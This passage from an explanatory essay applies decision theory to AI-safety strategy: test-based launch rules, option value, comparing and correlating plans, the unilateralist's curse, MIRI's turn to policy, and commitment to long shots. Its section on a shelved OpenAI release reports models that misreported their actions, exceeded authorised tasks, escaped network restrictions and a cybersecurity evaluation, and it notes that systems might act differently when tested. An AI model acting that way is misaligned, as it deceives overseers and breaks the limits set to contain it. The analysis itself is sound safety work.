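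| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

Passing the first test lowers her estimate of the current risk from 40% to 24%, and failing it raises the estimate to 64%. If the system passes both tests, the estimate falls to 13%. If it fails both, the estimate is 56%, even though the system has become safer in the meantime. Without any tests, her estimate would be 32% by then.

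To find the best policy, Bostrom divides time into steps of a twentieth of a year and works backwards from the last one. At each step, for each possible set of beliefs, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting one more step and then choosing well. This gives the decider a rule for what to do after any sequence of passes and fails, instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario described above, she waits an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, she would wait 3.9 years whatever the initial risk was.

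Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In that scenario, it raises the average delay from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where the third stage of safety work progresses at 10% a year rather than 5%, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing their tests are launched sooner. The average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people gain more from the earlier launches than they lose from the extra risk.

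Testing raises expected utility by 3.6% in the first of these scenarios and 3% in the second. Across all eight scenarios, the gain ranges from 0.06% to 3.6%. It is smallest where twenty years of steady progress have removed most of the risk before testing begins, so hardly any result would justify a long delay.

Bostrom says the gains are small partly because the tests are infrequent and imprecise. In the first scenario, the tests come about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years after the system exists. When the decider most needs to know whether to keep waiting, she gets almost no new evidence. The tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests might also show researchers what to fix, a benefit the model leaves out.

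Other assumptions may make testing look better than it is: the decider knows exactly how often a system of a given risk fails, a system can't behave well during a test and differently after the launch, the tests are harmless, and the decider acts on whatever they show. Bostrom stresses that testing has little value if the people in charge are unwilling or unable to act on the results.

### The value of keeping a choice open

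Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the plan no safer. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. They showed that the chance of learning more about what the land is worth is an extra reason to preserve it for now. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

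Suppose a dam would be worth 60 but would destroy a valley that is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and people will find out which next year. The valley's average value is 50, so someone who ignores the chance to learn builds the dam now. If she instead waits a year, which lowers the dam's value to 55, she has an even chance of keeping a valley worth 100 and an even chance of building the dam, for an average of 77.5. She would have no reason to wait if she could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, or if nobody were going to learn anything during the year.

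The same reasoning applies to a launch. Suppose that its risk is equally likely to be 5% or 75%, and that no amount of work will change it. Humanity has a 60% chance of surviving if it launches now and a 50% chance if it never launches. But if a test next year will reveal the risk, people can launch if it is 5% and abandon the plan if it is 75%. This raises their chance of survival to 72.5%, before accounting for the risk of extinction while they wait. They should wait unless that risk is above 17%.

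A decision to wait is usually easier to reverse than a launch, but not always. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause in AI development could harden into a permanent ban, or that computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ends. A pause could also move the work to less careful developers. He compares endless postponement to someone who has resolved to swim but won't get into the cold water, and could tell himself "not today" every day. If nobody ever launches because the next test might be more informative, the benefits are lost permanently, as they would be under a ban. To avoid that, people have to say before waiting what they expect to learn and by when.

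### A release that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company made this decision after internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

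The decision also withheld a model that was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the company planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. This is the policy in Bostrom's testing model, where a failed test leads to more safety work and another decision later. OpenAI didn't publish a probability of harm or the level it would accept, so outsiders can't check whether it set the right threshold.

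The stakes were far smaller than in the models above. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra didn't put humanity's survival at risk, and OpenAI could have withdrawn it later, although it couldn't have undone any harm in the meantime. But the case casts doubt on two of the models' assumptions. The first is that launch risk declines steadily. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model before it, but less reliable at staying within its limits. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two of its own predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. If developers use a delay to build more powerful systems as well as safer ones, the launch risk may rise while they wait.

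The second is that testing is harmless. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be working offline, found a gap in the company's network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In an earlier incident described by Digital Trends, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Keeping a model from the public removes only part of the risk, and each further round of training and testing adds more. In the stopping rule, that extra risk belongs in $h$, and it shortens the best wait unless developers can contain the systems they are studying.

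## What changes when there are several plans and several people deciding?

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two safety projects. The first would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, but only if governments agree to slow down AI development, which the foundation thinks is 20% likely. The second would raise it by a tenth of a percentage point, but only if companies keep racing each other, which the foundation thinks is 70% likely.

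The foundation should multiply each project's marginal effect by the probability of the circumstances in which it has that effect. The first project is worth 0.2 points (20% of 1) and the second is worth 0.07 (70% of 0.1). The first is nearly three times as good, although it will probably turn out to have been useless. If a plan has some effect in several circumstances, the products add up:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_w P(w)\,\Delta(w)$$

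Here $P(w)$ is the probability of circumstances $w$, and $\Delta(w)$ is the plan's marginal effect on survival in them. If humanity's future would be worth more in some circumstances than others, each term must also be multiplied by $V(w)$, the value of that future in $w$.

People can easily forget one of the factors. Someone who prepares only for the most likely future picks the project worth 0.07. Someone who looks only for the largest effect might prefer a third project, which adds five points in circumstances that have a 1% chance of occurring and so is worth only 0.05.

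### Do short AI timelines offer more leverage?

People who worry about AI disagree about when it will become dangerous, and many choose their work to suit a particular date. Some argue for preparing for the earliest plausible date, even if a later one is more likely. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines that argument by comparing three dates by which AI systems might do all AI research themselves: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" is the expected impact of a person's work if a given date turns out to be right.

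The case for concentrating on 2027 is that few people would be ready by then and the risk of AI systems seizing control from humanity would be higher, so there would be more risk to remove. But a later date leaves more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. If each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, the extra years amount to 1 to 2.5 more doublings. However, governments and other institutions would also have eight more years to prepare, which could leave fewer good opportunities for this community.

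The authors think people have neglected another consideration, which is how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a war would then ruin the future anyway. They assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and each of them guessed the chances of clearing four hurdles on the way there:

| Hurdle, if AI doesn't take over | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
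|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They don't adopt bad ideas or fail to strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
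| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

The last row multiplies the four above it. (The note gives 14% rather than 16% for Mia's 2045 figure, which doesn't match her own inputs. The correction lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in her estimates from 93% to about 75%.)

Mia and Will both find that 2035 has the best prospects. By 2027 there would be little time to prevent a small group from seizing power, while by 2045 China would be more likely to lead in AI, and both put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China led. Will's totals are far lower than Mia's, largely because he is much less confident that people with good enough values will have power. This hardly affects the comparison between dates, which depends only on the ratios between each person's totals. Mia estimates that the future after 2035 is worth about 30% more than the future after 2027,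 and Will estimates about 55% more.

A person who could lower the risk of takeover by one point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have equal leverage. Forethought's comparison leaves out how likely each date is, which the full rule also requires. If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 would have to remove about three times as much risk to be the better choice.

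The note's advice differs from person to person. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might be right to focus on a 2027 timeline, because skilled people would be the scarcest resource if time were that short. Funders should lean towards 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a longer run-up may let them hire AI systems as researchers. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should focus on 2045, because their work pays off only if AI doesn't take over, and a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, according to the note.

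The authors admit that the numbers are guesses. They had expected the later dates to come out best, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured 2027. The judgement about China is an obvious one to challenge. If China posed the same risk of extreme concentration of power as Mia assigns to the United States, her totals would become about 22%, 31% and 20%, so 2035 would still be best. But this test changes only her top row, and the authors' views about China affect other rows too.

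People have to choose what to work on before they know which date is right. Forethought points out that some work for later dates can't be left until the early date has passed, such as supporting politicians at the start of their careers or building up AI safety research in China. The value of starting this work now is the value that would be lost by waiting, which may be much smaller than the value of the work itself.

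### Plans for different levels of political will

The circumstances can also be political. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out separate plans for different levels of political will. A plan that assumes cooperative governments is no help if they turn out to be indifferent, so the probability of each level matters as much as the quality of the plan for it. An example with invented numbers shows how to compare them:

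| Circumstances | Probability | Humanity's chance of survival | Effect of a project designed for them | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to a worldwide halt | 5% | 90% | 4 points | 0.20 points |
| The leading company will delay for safety | 30% | 70% | 1 point | 0.30 points |
| Nobody in charge takes the risk seriously | 65% | 40% | 0.4 points | 0.26 points |

The three projects are about equally valuable, although their effects differ by a factor of ten. A campaign could instead try to change the probabilities in the second column. Survival is 50 points more likely in the top row than in the bottom row, so moving one point of probability from the bottom to the top would raise humanity's chance of survival by half a point, more than any of the three projects would. If the campaign moved only a tenth of a point, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.05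 points, less than any of the projects would.

The campaign and the projects also affect each other's value. If campaigners raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 10%, the project designed for a halt, perhaps a method of checking that countries comply, would be worth twice as much. Without such a method, a halt might not last, and the campaign would achieve less. People who evaluate each piece of work while holding everyone else's fixed may reject both, even if the two would be worth doing together.

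### Ten long shots

If ten plans each have an independent 5% chance of averting a catastrophe, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one works. If the plans are perfectly correlated, meaning that either all of them work or none does, that chance is only 5%.

Most sets of plans fall somewhere in between. Suppose that all ten depend on one shared assumption, and that their chances are independent if the assumption is true. Each plan has a 5% chance overall in every row of this table:

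| Chance that the assumption is true | Each plan's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The correlation between plans also determines whether another one is worth adding. If their chances are independent, the tenth plan adds about three percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, the tenth adds about a hundredth of a point, because at least one of the first nine will almost certainly succeed if the assumption holds. The money would be better spent on a plan that doesn't need the assumption, even one with only a 1% chance of success.

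Several plans can fail together if they depend on the same scientific theory, deadline, funder or government's goodwill. Ten research projects may use different methods and still all fail if dangerous AI arrives two years earlier than their leaders expect. One plan's failure can also hurt the others directly, for instance if a badly run campaign makes politicians unwilling to listen to anyone else. It helps to look for a single fact that would make most of the plans fail. The best plan to add to a long shot is one that would work in circumstances where the long shot would fail. If two plans each have a 5% chance of success and would never succeed in the same circumstances, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10%, slightly more than the 9.75% for independent plans.

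Variety helps in this way only because one success is enough. If ten projects each had a 5% chance of saving a different group of 100 people, they would save 50 people on average, whether or not their outcomes were correlated.

Variety also has a drawback, because dividing a fixed amount of effort leaves less for each plan. As shown in the third section, ten doublings of the odds raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%. Spread over ten plans that each start at 0.1%, the same ten doublings raise each chance only to 0.2%, for a combined chance of 2%. Concentrating effort is far better at the bottom of the logistic curve, where these plans start.

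Spreading effort works better where early work is the most productive. Suppose there are ten independent problems of unknown difficulty, and solving any one would be enough. People have already spent 10<sup>5</sup> hours on each, and each could take as many as 10<sup>9</sup>. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, spending another million hours evenly across all ten gives a 54% chance of solving at least one, while spending them all on a single problem gives only 26%. Before spreading its money, a group needs to know whether each plan could make progress with a small share. A treaty campaign that needs offices in ten capitals may be worthless with a tenth of its budget.

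Funders who decide separately can put too much money into one plan without meaning to. Suppose the first million dollars for plan X adds one percentage point to the chance of success and each further million adds half as much as the last, while plan Y starts at 0.6 points and declines in the same way. Four funders with a million each, who all choose X because it ranks first, add 1.9 points in total. If two of them choose Y instead, they add 2.4. Each funder needs to know what the others will do, because the effect of another million depends on how much the plan already has. A single donor can reasonably put everything into one plan if other people are funding the rest.

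### An institute that changed its plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, spent most of its history on the technical question of how to build AI systems far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. By the end of 2020, its leaders had largely lost hope in the research programme they had begun three years earlier. The institute started scaling back, and in 2023 it turned to communications and policy. MIRI says it made this change because research there and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

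The institute thought its new plan, policy efforts, was also very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) says it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop developing the most advanced AI for a very long time. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) concedes that persuading governments "will not be easy", but calls it the most viable path.

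These are rankings without percentages. A ranking is enough to choose between two plans that cost the same and would achieve the same thing, but a donor can't use it to compare either plan with a third use of the money.

The new hope came from reactions in 2023, when politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than the institute's staff had expected, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One staff member disagreed with the change, believing that research was what the institute did best and that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more within one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. The disagreement was about marginal effects, since policy could be humanity's best hope and still be a poor choice for an organisation of mathematicians if they could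 add little to it.

The two courses also depend on each other. MIRI wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, so a halt would be only the first stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 5% chance of happening, and that researchers would have a 50% chance of solving the problem during a halt and a 0.5% chance without one. The total chance of success is about 3%. Doubling the chance of a halt adds about 2.5 percentage points. Doubling the researchers' chance without a halt adds about half a point, and so does raising their chance during one from 50% to 60%. With these numbers, policy comes first, but some research is still worthwhile, and MIRI kept a little of it going. A campaign that failed politically but convinced young researchers that technical work was hopeless could leave humanity worse off.

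Since then, gains in attention and money have been easier to measure than any reduction in risk. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that the book was an instant bestseller and that a congressman held it up in Congress. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the institute's governance researchers compared several courses the world could take and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, an international halt backed by the ability to switch dangerous projects off. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose terms for such a halt that would keep current,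 safe applications available.

When the institute changed course, it didn't know whether the donors who had paid for mathematics would also pay for lobbying and books. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave, more than half of them new donors. Then the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which roughly tripled the institute's reserves.

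Governments have moved less. In its June 2026 update, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying in April that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. It also reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had come out in favour of having the option to slow or pause development. That is some progress, though an option to pause is much weaker than a worldwide halt. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* describes an interview in which Soares still put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50%, but insisted that it wasn't inevitable.

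It is hard to say how much of the change in mood the institute caused. MIRI itself links the recent debate to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from company heads and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. Some of this would have happened without the institute, and its plan deserves credit only for the rest. The new money does show that the plan has completed an early step, finding enough support to carry it out. It is much weaker evidence that the plan will complete the hardest step, getting governments to stop, because they could pay close attention to the risk and still refuse.

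### When any one person can act

When a long shot is harmless, having more people attempt it can only raise the chance of success. But when a plan can do harm, the risk grows with the number of people able to start it. Suppose that five people can each start a harmful plan, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the plan has a 41% chance of going ahead. With ten people that chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

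Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if all five people want what is best for humanity and judge the evidence without bias, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone and is the most likely to have overestimated the plan. The optimizer's curse works the same way, except that it involves one evaluator picking the best-looking of ten plans rather than several evaluators judging the same plan.

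Correlation helps here, although it is bad for a set of long shots. The curse is worst when the five people judge independently. If they always made the same mistake, the harmful plan would start only 10% of the time.

How the group decides makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each person would also correctly approve a good plan 90% of the time:

| Rule | A harmful plan starts | A good plan starts |
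|---|---|---|
| Anyone may start it | 41% | Almost 100% |
| One person, chosen at random, decides | 10% | 90% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

In the last row, anyone can block a plan, so the most pessimistic person decides and a good plan fails to start 41% of the time. This is the opposite of the fault in the first row. A majority vote largely avoids both faults because three people have to be mistaken to produce a wrong decision.

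Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The simplest is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also defer to the group by following a vote or an institution whose job is to decide. If they can't communicate, each person can allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence than she would if she were the only one able to act.

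The private correction can be very large. Suppose half of the plans these five people consider are good, and someone who approves of a plan should, on her own evidence, be 90% confident that it is good. Her decision matters only if the other four all hold back, because the plan starts if any of them approves. If she takes those four independent refusals into account, the chance that the plan is good falls to about 0.1%, so she should hold back too.

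That calculation assumes that the other four have considered the plan and rejected it. They may never have thought of it, or may lack the skill to carry it out, in which case their inaction is no evidence against it. This is a serious objection when the plan is new, as many long shots are. If everyone with an unusual idea treated their colleagues' inaction as evidence against it, nobody would try anything unusual. The remedy is to ask them, which is usually easy but can be dangerous if the plan involves something like instructions for making a pathogen.

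Deferring to a group also works badly if its members share a mistake or have something to hide. An employee who discovers that her company is concealing a danger shouldn't need a majority of its managers to agree before she reports it. The table's favourable figures for majority voting depend on voters making independent errors, which people who read the same books and work for the same employers don't do. Discussion can make this worse if everyone ends up agreeing with the most confident speaker. Having people write down their judgements before they talk may help.

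Sometimes the five people agree about the facts but disagree about whose lives to count. As the second section described, someone who counts only the living would accept a far higher launch risk than someone who counts future generations. A vote would show which view is more common, but not which is right. They still have a reason to respect the result, because each of them would be imposing a risk on people who reject it.

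The curse applies to launching superintelligence, which several companies may be able to do. Suppose that the true launch risk is 20%, that five developers each estimate it independently with a typical error of five percentage points, and that each will launch if its own estimate is below 15%. Each developer has a 16% chance of launching too early, and the chance that at least one of them does is 58%. The stopping rules in the previous section were for a single decider, but in a case like this the developer with the lowest estimate sets the launch date, and competition would push it earlier still.

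A developer that sees the problem and decides not to launch achieves little alone, because there is still a 50% chance that one of the other four will launch. This is an argument for a binding agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would take the decision away from individual developers. Its signatories could make the opposite mistake and keep a safe system from ever being built, particularly if any of them could veto a launch. The agreement also might not restrain every developer, and if it held back only three of the five, there would still be a 29% chance of a launch that came too early.

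## Can one commit to a plan while expecting it to fail?

Many long shots take years of work, and the people doing the work can give up at any point. Suppose that a group's plan costs 5 in its first stage and 5 in its second, and would be worth 100 if it worked. If the group completes both stages, the plan has a 20% chance of success. But the members know that groups like theirs often lose heart after the first stage, and a half-finished plan achieves nothing. If $q$ is the probability that they will finish, the expected value of starting is

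$$q\,(0.2 \times 100 - 10) - (1-q)\times 5 = 15q - 5$$

They should start only if $q$ is above one third. If it is 40%, the plan has an 8% chance of success overall.

An outsider could estimate the 20% as well as the members can, because it depends on the world, but the 40% depends partly on what the members decide to do. Expecting to finish or to quit can make that outcome more likely, because a group that expects to finish will hire people for the second stage, while a group that expects to quit may not.

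Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but, if he accepts, will probably never write the review. If he factors his own laziness into the decision, he seems to be excusing himself, but if he ignores it, the editor may get no review.

### Deciding to do what one will probably not do

A smoker decides to quit, throws away her cigarettes and moves her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. She has read that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed, and she has no reason to think she is different. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, argues that she faces a dilemma. If she believes that she will never smoke again, her belief goes against the evidence. If she believes that she probably will smoke again, her decision doesn't seem serious, and it is hard to see why she changed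 the booking.

His solution is that she should decide whether she will smoke, rather than predict it, because it is up to her. He counts something as up to you if the only way you could fail is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to you in this sense, but getting into Yale Law School isn't, because your best effort may not be good enough. He argues that when an action is up to you and you have good reason to do it, you should believe that you will do it, whatever the statistics suggest. The smoker's doctor, who isn't making the decision, should go by the statistics.

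For the group, this argument applies at most to whether they will finish. Whether the finished plan works depends on other people and on whether the idea is right. So even if Marušić is correct, the members can resolve to finish, believe that they will, and still think the plan has a four-in-five chance of failing.

The main objection to Marušić's view is that it licenses wishful thinking, and he accepts that it does, within limits. Most beliefs are supposed to match a truth that is already settled, but someone who decides to have an espresso, and therefore believes she will have one, can make her belief true. Nobody can make God exist by believing in him, so the argument doesn't justify believing in God on the grounds that the belief would be useful. In the Bible, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny knowing him three times. Marušić accepts that his view implies Peter is right to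 go on intending not to, and right not to believe the prediction, though he suspects that some readers will take this as a refutation.

The limits rule out wishful thinking on most subjects, but it can still do harm where he allows it. Suppose the group could spend 1 on training a deputy leader, which would raise its chance of finishing from 40% to 80%. By the formula above, this would add 6 to the plan's expected value. A group that believes it will finish anyway has no reason to train one. In a later paper, *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) says that a sensible person keeps the evidence in view as a sign of how difficult the task is. Difficulty is a reason to take precautions, but to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, the group has to estimate how much it changes the chance of finishing.

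A person may not need to believe that a plan will succeed in order to commit to it. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) describe a student who turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country to start a PhD. Her commitment is plainly sincere, even though she is unsure whether she will finish. They conclude that a person can commit to a goal with whatever expectations her evidence supports, as long as she thinks success is possible.

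### Grit and the evidence for giving up

Morton and Paul focus mainly on what happens after someone commits, when things go wrong. They argue that people often abandon hard goals because they lose confidence, and that willpower is only part of the explanation. A novelist's rejections are painful, but they are also evidence against success, since most writers who receive them never find recognition. Yet someone who switched whenever another option looked better would complete few difficult projects, because most look hopeless at some stage.

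Their solution relies on the claim that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion. People differ in how much evidence they need before changing their minds, and within limits, no single standard is correct. So a person may choose a reasonable standard that protects her from giving up too soon. A student who hasn't chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, she can reasonably require much more than one bad exam before she concludes that she isn't good enough.

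Morton and Paul prefer to discuss plain beliefs rather than probabilities, but their idea can be put in numbers. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of being sound and misses three deadlines. How far this should lower the 20% depends on how much more often unsound plans miss deadlines than sound ones do. If they miss each deadline twice as often, the chance falls to 3%. If they miss only 1.2 times as often, it falls to 13%. If the evidence doesn't settle which figure is right and the threshold for continuing is 10%, the group could reasonably either stop or continue, and a group committed to the plan may use the 1.2 figure.

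Someone committed to a goal still can't ignore the evidence, however. The physics student should change how she studies, and if the bad results continue, she should eventually lower her expectations sharply. Commitment also doesn't justify optimism about a goal that was already hopeless. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes isn't justified in expecting a world-class running career just because they have resolved to have one.

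Marušić objects that, on Morton and Paul's account, people who thought less carefully about setbacks beforehand have more freedom to persist afterwards. A group that judged before it started that a missed deadline would be strong evidence against the plan can't treat the same event as weak evidence merely because it has since committed itself. Marušić thinks persistence is reasonable to the extent that the outcome depends on one's own efforts. A graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal can seem sensible, while a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds does not. That seems right, but it may not require a special rule about belief. If the student learns from each rejection, her odds improve, and an impartial observer should take that into account too.

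*Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) explains perseverance in terms of hope. Morton and Paul object that a person guided by hope against her own beliefs has two estimates of her chances, one that she believes and one that she acts on, and would have to say that she is hopeful although there is very little hope. They accept that hope makes more sense for people with no good alternative, such as the seriously ill. Someone who thinks humanity is doomed unless the plan works is in much the same position.

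Morton and Paul also warn that grit suits people who can recover from failure. They cite an anecdote about Princeton students struggling in organic chemistry, a course that medical schools look at closely. Advisers suggested dropping it and taking it again later. Most white and Asian students agreed, but black students more often persisted, and many of them received low grades that damaged their chances of admission. Morton and Paul suggest that people for whom a setback would be devastating should stay alert to signs of failure even after committing themselves. By the same reasoning, a group whose plan could destroy what it is meant to save should stop on much weaker evidence than a group whose failure would only waste money.

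### When it pays not to know

The crudest way to protect one's confidence is to avoid finding out the odds. Morton and Paul reject this, because a writer who never gets feedback can't improve. But economists have described conditions in which ignorance helps, including Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti in a model published in 2000, and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who applied similar reasoning to self-confidence in 2002. Both models concern people who give extra weight to the present. Such a person sincerely plans to do unpleasant work next week, but when the time comes she would rather not.

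Suppose that finishing a project will cost 10 tomorrow and pay 100 the day after if it works. Today both days are in the future, so she weighs them equally and wants to finish if the chance of success is above 10%. Tomorrow the cost will be immediate, and she will count the later reward at only half its value. She will then finish only if

$$0.5 \times p \times 100 > 10$$

or if the chance is above 20%. Now suppose that the chance is equally likely to be 14% or 30%, and that she can find out today for free.

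| | If the chance is 14% | If the chance is 30% | Average value, as she sees it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't find out | She finishes: +4 | She finishes: +20 | 12 |
| She finds out | She quits: 0 | She finishes: +20 | 10 |

If she doesn't learn the chance, she will estimate it at 22% tomorrow and keep working. If she learns that it is 14%, she will quit a project that she now wants to finish, so knowing leaves her worse off by 2. The group in the fifth section would act whether the chance was 14% or 30%, so learning which it was had no value to them. Good's theorem, which implies that free evidence never does harm on average, doesn't apply to her because she can't trust her later self to choose what she now considers best.

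Not knowing the chance helps her only when the bad news would fall between her two thresholds. If the chance were either 2% or 42%, the average would still be 22%, but at 2% she would be right to quit. Finding out which it was would then raise the average value from 12 to 16.

A better remedy is for her to give a friend a deposit of 4 today, which she forfeits if she quits. At 14%, finishing will seem to her tomorrow like a loss of 3 (half of 14, minus 10), so she will finish rather than lose the deposit, and she can safely look at the odds. For an organisation, the later self may be a new director or tired staff. Keeping the odds from them means deceiving them, and it leaves them unable to improve the plan or notice that it has become dangerous.

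### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky proposed a way to stay motivated without hiding the odds. His post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" appeared on April Fools' Day in 2022, but he meant most of it. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so low that doubling it would only move it "from 0% to 0%", and that people find it hard to keep fighting for so small a change. He suggested they aim instead for what he called dignity, measured by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. A person can gain some dignity this year even if humanity later dies out.

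*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the reasoning. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing. To avoid this, they could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or change their beliefs or their goal. A false belief is dangerous because people draw further conclusions from it and then make bad predictions and silly decisions. A new goal is less likely to distort their judgement. It also seldom changes which option looks best, since any step that is certain to raise the probability of survival also raises the log-odds. But the two goals can favour different options when a step's effects are uncertain, as the third section showed.

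Yudkowsky also repeated his character Coral's warning, described in the third section, against assuming one unlikely thing after another because a plan needs them to be true. Suppose each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being true, and the plan has a 50% chance of success if they all are. A planner who has stopped noticing the assumptions still thinks the plan has a 50% chance, but its real chance is 5% with one assumption, 0.5% with two, and 0.05% with three.

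A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish's reply to the post, recalls Yudkowsky saying that one can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. Yudkowsky expected any rescue to involve a lucky surprise, but probably not the one a given plan needed. He therefore thought people should keep "mentally living in the world you think is reality" and be ready to use whatever luck came.

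### Playing to your outs

Ladish, who works on AI risk, agreed with the strategy but found the name depressing. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for her outs, the draws that would still let her win, and plays so that she will win if one of them comes.

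Suppose a card player has 40 cards left in her deck and will lose unless she next draws one of the two that would save her. She should play as if one of them is coming, because in the other 95% of cases she loses whatever she does. But she shouldn't believe that one is coming, and if a friend offers an even bet on the game, she should bet against herself. Under the previous section's rule for comparing plans, the cases where she loses anyway add nothing to any option, so they don't affect which play is best. They still matter for other decisions, such as how much to bet on the game.

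Several readers objected that nobody can count the cards in real life. One recommended imagining somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until the lesson sinks in. Suppose a drastic plan would raise humanity's chance of survival by 30 percentage points in circumstances with a 5% probability, and lower it by two points in all others, perhaps by discrediting more careful work. The expected gain is 1.5 points and the expected loss is 1.9, so the plan does more harm than good on average, but a planner who ignores the other 95% of cases will count only the gain.

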